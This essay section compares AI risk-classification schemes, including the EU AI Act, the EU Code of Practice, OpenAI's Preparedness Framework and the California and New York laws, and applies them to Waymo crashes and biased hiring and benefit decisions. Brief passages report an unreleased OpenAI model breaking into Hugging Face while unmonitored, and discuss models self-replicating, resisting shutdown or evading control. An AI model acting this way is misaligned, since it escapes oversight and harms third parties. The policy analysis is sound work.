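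The definition has little direct effect on how the Act treats a particular system, because legislators sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance:

- Prohibited practices include scoring people on their social behaviour and manipulating them in ways that cause significant harm.
- High-risk systems include safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts (Annex I), and a list of uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and policing (Annex III). Their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.
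- Systems with transparency duties include chatbots, which must not leave people thinking that they are talking to a human.
- All other systems face almost no new duties.

Some organizations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they put a high-risk AI system to use. This duty applies to public authorities and to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, as a scholarly note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

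The Act's tiers resemble the Council's intolerable, intermediate and normal areas. But the Council's assessors would score a risk to find its area, whereas a company under the Act looks up the tier for its system's purpose. If one hiring program wrongly rejects 1 in 10 qualified applicants and another wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000, both are high-risk because both screen applicants. This method is crude, but a company can use it before it has any record of errors, which makers of a new technology seldom have.

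Criteria matter more when the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants to add a use to Annex III. Article 7 allows this only in areas the annex covers, and only if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven factors to consider, including how widely people use the system, how far it acts on its own, what harm it has already done, how intense future harm could be and whether that harm could affect many people.

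Three of the factors concern fairness, which Klinke and Renn cover with a single equity criterion. The Commission must consider whether the harm would fall disproportionately on one group, whether people can opt out, and whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the system. The Commission must also weigh the size and likelihood of the benefits, for which the Council had no criterion.

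The reversibility factor favours regulation in general but hardly helps to rank one use against another. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission considers how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome with the technical means available. But under the same clause, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Only systems that threaten one of those three can join the list, so the factor favours adding almost every candidate. For example, the clause treats both a death and a discriminatory job rejection that an employer might correct within a week as hard to reverse.

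The EU changed the timetable in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the EU did not withdraw any rule that already applied.

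The amendments also added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendments kept the Act's tiers. Article 7, which contains the Act's longest list of criteria, also follows the new timetable and won't apply until December 2027.

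### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A list of uses is a poor way to classify the risks of a general-purpose AI model, since the same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants and write malicious software. The EU AI Act has separate rules for these models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

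The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how companies can meet the stricter rules. Signing the Code is voluntary and is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Appendix 1 treats the three parts of the legal definition as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk and adds six "contributing characteristics".

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Closest WBGU criterion |
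|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's abilities or may appear only in the most advanced models | None |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Ubiquity, in part |
| High velocity | The harm can come quickly, perhaps before anyone can limit it | Delay effect, reversed |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | None |
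| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes are permanent, or repairing them takes extraordinary effort, resources or time | Persistency and reversibility |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | None |

Reach differs slightly from ubiquity, which refers to geographical spread. If every hospital in one small country relied on the same model, the model would have considerable reach but little geographical spread. Cascading harm is close to what Perrow called tight coupling, where one failure sets off the next. Asymmetric impact is a relevant criterion for AI because a handful of people could use the technology against millions. The Council had little reason to score asymmetric impact, because hardly any of its 21 risks involved an attacker.

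The Code and the Council treat speed in opposite ways. Samwald and colleagues regard a fast harm as more worrying because people may not be able to contain it in time. The Council worried about long delays because governments are then tempted to do nothing. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company that looks for high velocity will not notice a Cassandra risk, whose harm is delayed.

The six characteristics also have less influence than their prominence suggests. Appendix 1 does not state how many of them a risk must have. Whatever the characteristics indicate, every signatory must examine four specified risks:

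- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A company uses the characteristics to decide which risks to add to these four. It must draw on a long list of examples, including discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. In cases of doubt, the Code refers companies to the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity.

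The Code's signatories address incertitude by recognising the precautionary principle where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. They also agree to extrapolate from current trends when they look for risks, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These commitments resemble the advice for Pythia risks, but they involve forecasts rather than limits on where and when anyone may use the model.

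Under the Code, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, which can read them unredacted. Klinke and Renn reserved the decision about which risks are acceptable for social and political bodies, but here the company that profits from the model proposes the criteria first.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Many AI companies also have safety policies of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is useful here because it states its selection criteria openly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a risk its closest attention only if the risk meets all five:

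1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from an AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
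5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

Three "Tracked Categories" met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

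Requiring all five is much more selective than the Council's rule, under which one bad score is usually enough to remove a risk from the normal area. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. Requiring five yeses accepts one of them, while requiring at least one yes accepts 31. The Council wanted to catch everything that might need special treatment, while OpenAI wanted to concentrate its most demanding work on a few dangers and covers many lesser harms in its other safety policies.

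Because OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, it handles uncertainty differently from the Council, which saw large uncertainty as a reason for special measures. OpenAI puts a potentially severe risk that nobody can yet test for in a "Research Category". It studies the risk, tries to develop tests and shares findings where it can, but sets no High or Critical threshold.

OpenAI puts both nuclear and radiological risks in a Research Category, although it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe. Its main reasons are that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI also puts a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown in a Research Category, because it considers the descriptions of how this would cause harm too immature.

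OpenAI's approach has a practical justification. A threshold can trigger a safeguard only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, so a company with an unmeasurable threshold would apply the safeguard always or never. But regulators can use tools that don't require such measurement, like the limits on place and time that Klinke and Renn recommend for Pythia risks. OpenAI does something similar for a few Research Categories. For example, if a model passes a threshold in any Tracked Category, the company must also report on safeguards against the model acting without human direction.

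When there is doubt about a type of risk, it stays at a lower level. Uncertainty about a particular model is treated more cautiously. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

The fifth criterion excludes harms that are both slow and repairable. If asbestos were an AI risk, it would probably meet this criterion, because the cancers come late but nobody can undo the exposure. Gradual climate change would be harder to classify, because governments have feasible ways to limit it but use them slowly. A strict reader could say that it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. A Cassandra risk can therefore fail the criterion because a remedy exists, even if nobody is using it.

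OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how the severity criterion works. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, *Fortune*). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society must respond but denied that this excuses the company. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model might well cause severe harm, but that harm would be hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

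The five criteria do not include probability. They require only a plausible path, and the company considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Until then, it uses the model's capabilities as a proxy for probability. This is common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. There are no accident statistics for a disaster that has never happened, but a company can test a model's abilities in days. However, a capable model does harm only if someone misuses it or it misbehaves, and ability tests do not measure how often that will happen.

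### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI issued the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, and uses it alongside its older policy. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had excluded by its own criteria, because the EU Code names that risk. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no tiers for it and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

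Events in the summer strained the older policy. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

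In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept using the old thresholds, though. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating from the company.

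Later documents focus on making models safe at each stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should produce structured safety documents before they continue the most advanced training. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups safeguards by stage. The company isolates models from other systems during research, tests and monitors their behaviour during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at release.

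This makes sense after Hugging Face, where the harm came before any release. But the new documents do not replace the five criteria, because a stage of development is not a feature of a harm, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new list. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November, comes closest to adding a criterion. It favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That concerns the balance of power between humans and machines, which none of the Council's nine criteria measures.

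### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

Two American states put numbers in their laws, which the Council and the EU avoided. California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

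- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that bring it close to California's law.

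In its own policy, OpenAI uses "severe" only for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower. OpenAI uses the lower figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but mentions only deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of catastrophe, and an accident that killed 200 people would meet only the lower one. Neither set of figures follows from science, but in California and New York elected politicians at least set them, as Klinke and Renn wanted.

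The words "single incident" matter as much as the numbers. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and bad answers kill 1 in 100,000 of them each year. That would be 100 deaths a year, twice California's figure, but each person would die in a separate incident, so the law would not treat this as a catastrophic risk. Klinke and Renn's 2002 article leaves out car crashes for the same reason.

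A fixed threshold leaves less to argue about. A company can dispute whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths, but it can't claim that 50 deaths are too few to matter. However, the threshold excludes any harm that isn't measured in deaths or the cost of damage, no matter how long it lasts or how unfairly it is distributed.

### Catalogues that sort by cause or subject

Other schemes sort AI risks without attaching rules to them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, began with 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. One part records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. Another part sorts the risks into seven subject areas, such as discrimination, misinformation, and privacy and security.

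The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into three groups. Malicious use covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and crimes such as fraud. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. EU law uses "systemic" differently, to include cyberattacks and weapons.

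Grouping risks by cause can put very different dangers together. A chatbot that invents a court case and an AI system that escapes human control both count as malfunctions, but a lawyer can correct the invented case in minutes, while the loss of control might be permanent. Because a catalogue organized by cause doesn't separate these risks, as the Council's criteria would, it is a poor guide to how strict a rule should be.

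Knowing the cause of a risk helps in choosing the safeguard. If terrorists want a model's help with a weapon, its developer can train it to refuse and can monitor its users. If the model is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions, the developer has to retrain or contain it. OpenAI accordingly keeps separate lists of safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models. The Council's nine criteria don't distinguish these cases.

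The catalogues are also less selective. The International AI Safety Report includes job losses and declining human autonomy, although both may come gradually and cause no single incident. Neither would easily qualify under SB 53 or OpenAI's fifth criterion.

### The missing criteria

All the laws and policies use extent of damage as a criterion, and all except the state laws also use reversibility. None uses mobilization. Under Article 7(2), reports and documented allegations can support adding a use to the high-risk list, but only as evidence that harm has happened or is likely. Public anger does not count in itself. Klinke and Renn, by contrast, scored social conflict separately.

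No instrument treats a long delay before harm as a reason for extra care, but two call for extra care when harm would come quickly. This is defensible for a company, because its influence over a fast harm is greatest before release, while a slow harm leaves time for others to act. It is harder to defend for a government, because the Cassandra class is meant for cases in which governments waste that time.

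Because of these two gaps, an official relying only on these instruments could not identify a Cassandra or a Medusa risk, and would rarely have reason to use discursive management.

Only the AI Act makes real use of equity as a criterion, and only the Code makes real use of persistency. In the table, "reversed" means that the opposite feature counts as the warning sign.

| Criterion | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's five criteria | SB 53 and RAISE |
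|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Yes: severity and number of people | Yes: severity and market impact | Yes: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes: fixed numbers of casualties or $1 billion |
| Probability of occurrence | Yes, in the definition of risk | Yes, through the Act's definition | No: a plausible path is enough | Partly: no figure |
| Incertitude | Partly: documented concerns can count | Yes: precaution where data are poor | Reversed: the risk must be measurable | No |
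| Ubiquity | Partly: extent of use | Partly: reach | No | No |
| Persistency | No | Yes, together with reversibility | No | No |
| Reversibility | Yes, but it hardly separates one use from another | Yes | Yes, unless the harm is immediate | No |
| Delay effect | No | Reversed: high velocity | Reversed: immediate harm | No |
| Violation of equity | Yes: three factors | No: discrimination is only an example of a risk | No | No |
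| Potential of mobilization | No | No | No | No |

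## Frequent harms to individuals: driverless-car crashes and biased decisions

Driverless cars and automated decisions about jobs or benefits mostly harm one person at a time. For example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, or a program turns down a qualified applicant. The same software runs millions of times, so the total harm can be large even though neither event is a catastrophe. Klinke and Renn's 2002 article leaves frequent small accidents out of its six classes, but its nine criteria and three areas still apply to them.

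### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the reduction is 95%.

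Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. The company's researchers estimate the injury-crash rate for human drivers from police records in the same counties. They adjust this rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most because dense districts have more crashes. They count crashes regardless of who caused them.

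The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The second figure is close to Waymo's own, although both analyses rely on the company's crash reports and mileage. Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in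 San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The comparison has other limits. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways. None of the cities gets much snow, and the researchers cannot adjust for the time of day. They also pool every version of the software, so years of good driving could mask a bad recent release. Waymo has too few miles to publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as average, about three deaths would be expected over their whole distance. With so few expected, a count of one or six would be very weak evidence that the cars were safer or more dangerous than average.

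Even so, crash rates per mile give regulators most of what they need for routine management. A century of driving has shown what a crash does to people. Crashes are frequent enough that a wrong estimate becomes clear within months and insurers can set premiums. Kusche (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk* that this kind of risk calculation manages a regular pattern that only statistics make visible, and doesn't try to prevent any particular accident.

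This pattern is visible here because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody can work out how often other companies' driverless cars crash. A regulator could therefore reasonably classify Waymo's ordinary crashes as a normal risk but decline to classify a competitor's crashes the same way, even if the cars were identical.

### One fault in thousands of cars

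Insurers also assume that accidents are mostly independent. If a driver in Phoenix misjudges a junction, drivers in Austin are no more likely to do the same. Waymo's cars share software, so the same error can occur in both cities.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking the bus. According to Waymo's report to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all 3,067 vehicles covered had the fault. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The feature that keeps cars from blocking buses predated the release, and caused this behaviour only in combination with the new prediction method. Perrow's work on normal accidents concerns interactions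 of this kind.

Roadworks caused more trouble. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. The company suspended freeway driving, updated the whole fleet by 29 June and recalled 3,871 vehicles, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records. (A "recall" here is a formal notice of a safety defect. The cars get new software and stay on the road.)

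The update did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

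Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy on 30 November. The other came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall before filing it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also asking whether the school-bus fix failed, since most of the violations they are examining came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

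Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, but the 82% figure would not have reflected any of this because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes.

A good safety record can mislead if a single fault could make many cars crash at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 driverless cars, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury crash in any month, so the fleet averages four a month. If the crashes are independent, a month with 15 or more should happen about once in 50,000 months. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance each month of a faulty update that makes a tenth of the cars crash, the 400 resulting crashes add an average of four a month and double the expected harm. There is still about a 70% chance that three years will pass without a faulty update. The record would then show about four crashes a month, and an insurer who relied on it would charge half of what is needed to cover the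 expected harm.

The hypothetical fault is far worse than anything Waymo has reported. Real faults appear only when a car meets the situation that triggers them, and a company can install an update on a few cars first. Sharing software also speeds up repairs. Waymo corrected the prediction fault across its fleet in less than two weeks, while no comparable fix exists for human drivers who ignore school buses. Still, Klinke and Renn listed the coupling of previously independent sources of risk among the trends regulators would have to face, and a driverless fleet is a very clear example.

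### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, based on estimates, and corrects the amount later. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for this benefit by their risk of error. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why those applications had scored high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the model had used non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The authority called this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

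A high score exposed a family to harsh rules, even though it didn't prove fraud. Officials could stop payments during a check. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay a small share of the costs, officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. Parents accused of intent or gross negligence also lost the chance to repay in affordable instalments.

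When the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, the usual estimate was 26,000 affected parents. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. The authorities also placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020, according to Statistics Netherlands. The agency later compared affected families with similar ones and found no clear evidence that the affair had caused these removals, so the figure should not be treated as a measure of harm done by an algorithm.

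The model did only part of the damage. Wrongful demands began years before it was introduced, human officials made the accusations, and the courts accepted all-or-nothing repayment until 2019. An unbiased model would have sent different families into the same process. The harm a wrong score does therefore depends on what the institution does next, and an assessor who studies only the software will miss most of that harm.

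In 2017 a legal adviser in the tax administration warned her superiors that they were treating parents unlawfully, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families. The cabinet did not fall until more than three years later.

### Software that screens job applicants

Employers use similar scoring to decide whom to interview. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through systems from Workday, an American software company, and got none of them. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. The company denies the charge and says employers make the hiring decisions.

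In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the discrimination suit *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The judge replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason not to notify people of the case. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but if age bias caused just one in a thousand of those rejections, it would have caused 1.1 million.

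Researchers can test for bias by changing only the details in an application that suggest the applicant's identity. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five widely used language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher than men and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off score, these differences changed an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

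Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), by contrast, found that models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Both studies tested general models rather than the products employers buy, and newer models may behave differently. Together they suggest that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model and the instructions, so finding no bias in one employer's system is weak evidence that another's is unbiased.

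A gap of a few percentage points in error rates is easy to dismiss. Suppose 10 million people apply for jobs through one screening program in a year, and half of them are qualified, 4 million from a majority group and 1 million from a minority. The program wrongly rejects 5% of the qualified majority applicants and 7% of the qualified minority applicants.

| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Share |
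|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4,000,000 | 200,000 | 5% |
| Minority | 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 7% |
| All | 5,000,000 | 270,000 | 5.4% |

An employer who looks only at the average sees an error rate of 5.4%, barely worse than 5%. But the two-percentage-point gap adds 20,000 wrongful refusals a year, all in one group. None of the 70,000 rejected minority applicants can tell whether they are among those 20,000.

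A shared program makes this harm worse too. If each minority applicant tries three employers whose programs make independent mistakes, about 340 of the million will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the three employers use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the number is 70,000. A single fault then shuts each of those people out of a large part of the job market, much as Mobley says happened to him.

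### Scoring the two harms

Neither harm gets one clean score on every criterion. The published definitions support something like this:

| Criterion | Driverless-car crashes | Biased decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of damage | Usually minor, occasionally a death | Usually minor, ruinous for some |
| Probability of occurrence | Low per mile | Uncertain for one person, close to one across millions |
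| Incertitude | Low for ordinary crashes, high for shared faults | High, since few people learn why they failed |
| Ubiquity | Limited to cities with the service | As wide as the software's use |
| Persistency | Brief, except for serious injuries | From days to decades |
| Reversibility | Yes for cars, no for deaths | Yes for a quick correction, no for lost years |
| Delay effect | None | Little, though discovery may take years |
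| Violation of equity | Moderate: pedestrians bear a risk without riding | High: the harm falls mainly on one group |
| Potential of mobilization | Moderate | Low while hidden, very high after exposure |

Ordinary driverless-car crashes fit the normal area because they resemble the crashes that human drivers cause, which existing traffic law, insurance and liability were built to handle. The main argument for treating them as an intermediate risk instead is that some people intensely dislike driverless cars, and crowds have set several on fire.

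A fault that makes much of a fleet crash at once causes damage in a different way, so it should be assessed separately. The number of cars on the road at one time roughly limits the worst case, but nobody can say how likely such a fault is, which points to Cyclops. Damocles is the main alternative and would fit better if Waymo's tests could show that the fault is very improbable. That is hard to argue after at least five recalls in twelve months, including one for cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes, even though none of the faults led to a mass accident.

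### How the decision tree misfiles bias

Bias has no comparable place in the scheme. An assessor who evaluates each decision separately sees a refusal that denies one person one opportunity, takes effect immediately and is easy to correct. Hardly anyone protests, because rejected applicants seldom learn that equally qualified applicants were accepted. The assessor would therefore classify bias as a normal risk, which under the scheme should be left to existing law.

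If the applicants do find out and protest, the social conflict takes the risk out of the normal area, so the assessor has to choose a class. If the experts still count each decision separately, they will rate both probability and damage as low. Bias is then a Medusa risk because the public is alarmed, and the regulator's first task is to build confidence.

Classifying biased decisions as a Medusa risk would have been disastrous for the Dutch parents. Many of them were complaining about real harm, but officials trusted their own files over the complaints. The Medusa class fits electromagnetic fields because researchers looked for an injury and found none. Experts may rate the risk of bias as low only because they have never compared outcomes between groups.

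As with car crashes, counting harms by the year reverses the classification. Across 10 million applications, thousands of wrongful refusals are practically certain, which Klinke and Renn would call plainly intolerable. The decision tree has no step for choosing the unit over which to count harms.

Pythia fits untested software better. It is well established that programs become biased by learning patterns from past decisions, some of which were unfair, but nobody knows how many people a particular product harms, or how badly. It also makes sense to follow Pythia's rules here by trying the program on a few vacancies, comparing the results between groups, and extending its use only if they are acceptable. But Pythia stops fitting once an audit has measured the gap, because the uncertainty that justified the class is gone, even though the discrimination is still there.

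The Dutch affair also resembles a Cassandra risk, because officials had warnings and carried on. In the typology, however, people fail to act on Cassandra risks because the damage takes a long time to appear, whereas the parents suffered within weeks. Only public recognition of their suffering came late, which the delay criterion doesn't measure.

### Whether the equity criterion is enough

The objection that the tree classifies bias as normal has a good answer. A defender of the scheme could reply that Klinke and Renn made equity a separate criterion in 2002 to handle such cases. Bias clearly violates that criterion, so a biased program would leave the normal area even if nobody protested.

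But the equity criterion, as defined, compares those who bear a risk with those who benefit from it, so it can miss discrimination, which is a difference between two groups who both bear the risk. A program that wrongly rejected 7% of every group would still save the employer money and harm the applicants it wrongly rejected. The gap between those who benefit and those who are harmed would be as wide as with the biased program, so the criterion would give both programs much the same score even though only the biased one discriminates.

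One way to defend the criterion is to count majority applicants among the beneficiaries, because they get jobs that rejected minority applicants would have won. This works where people compete for a fixed number of places, but not for childcare benefits, since no Dutch parent received more money because the state wrongly demanded repayment from another.

Measuring the difference between groups is also harder than it sounds. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 benefit claimants, with 100 fraudsters in group A and 200 in group B. A program that flags 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of the honest claimants in each group has equal error rates. It flags 80 fraudsters and 90 honest people in group A, and 160 fraudsters and 80 honest people in group B. So 53% of the people flagged in group A are innocent, compared with 33% in group B. An official who treats every flagged person as a suspect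 will therefore be wrong much more often about group A. When fraud rates differ between groups, no imperfect program can equalise both its error rates and the share of flagged people who are innocent, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

Kusche sees a wide gap between fairness as a value and any number meant to represent it. Some researchers she discusses would use such numbers only as evidence for courts to weigh in a particular case. She also notes that many worries about AI concern applications that work as intended. A hiring program that accurately copies an employer's past preferences is reliable in an engineer's sense, but this means it also copies any bias in those preferences.

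The typology has no separate class for equity, so even if assessors agreed on how to measure it, a biased program that moved out of the normal area could still be classified as Medusa.

### Permits and recalls, audits and appeals

For ordinary crashes, practice comes close to the advice for normal risks, with some additions. California requires a permit, federal rules require crash reports, and a company must file a recall when it finds a safety defect. Regulators treat shared faults more strictly. The freeway ban restricts where the cars can drive, as Klinke and Renn recommend for Pythia risks, although this risk looks more like Cyclops. The ban let the regulator stop the dangerous use within days, without waiting for a probability estimate, while service on city streets continued.

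The weak point is checking whether a repair has worked. Waymo declared the roadworks fault fixed in June, but its cars were driving into closed lanes again by October. IIHS says the current reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. That is a serious gap for a Cyclops risk, where the first task is to find out the probability.

Hiring and welfare software has no permit that a regulator can restrict and no recall process. The EU AI Act classes both uses as high-risk, but the duties attached to that class won't apply until December 2027. European data-protection law already gives people a right to human review when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. That right would not have helped the Dutch parents much, because officials did review their cases. It is also of little use to people who don't suspect a mistake.

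American rules vary by place. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated screening to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. They need not cover age or disability, so a program could pass while doing what Mobley alleges. Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported at least 17 possible violations in December 2025.

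California's rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that its discrimination law covers automated hiring decisions and require employers to keep the data for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment and required employers to disclose their use of AI. Both states treat rejection by biased software as a real injury, which is a sounder approach than the measures recommended for the Medusa class. But applicants or officials still have to discover the bias, and employers don't have to report wrongful rejections the way Waymo has to report crashes.

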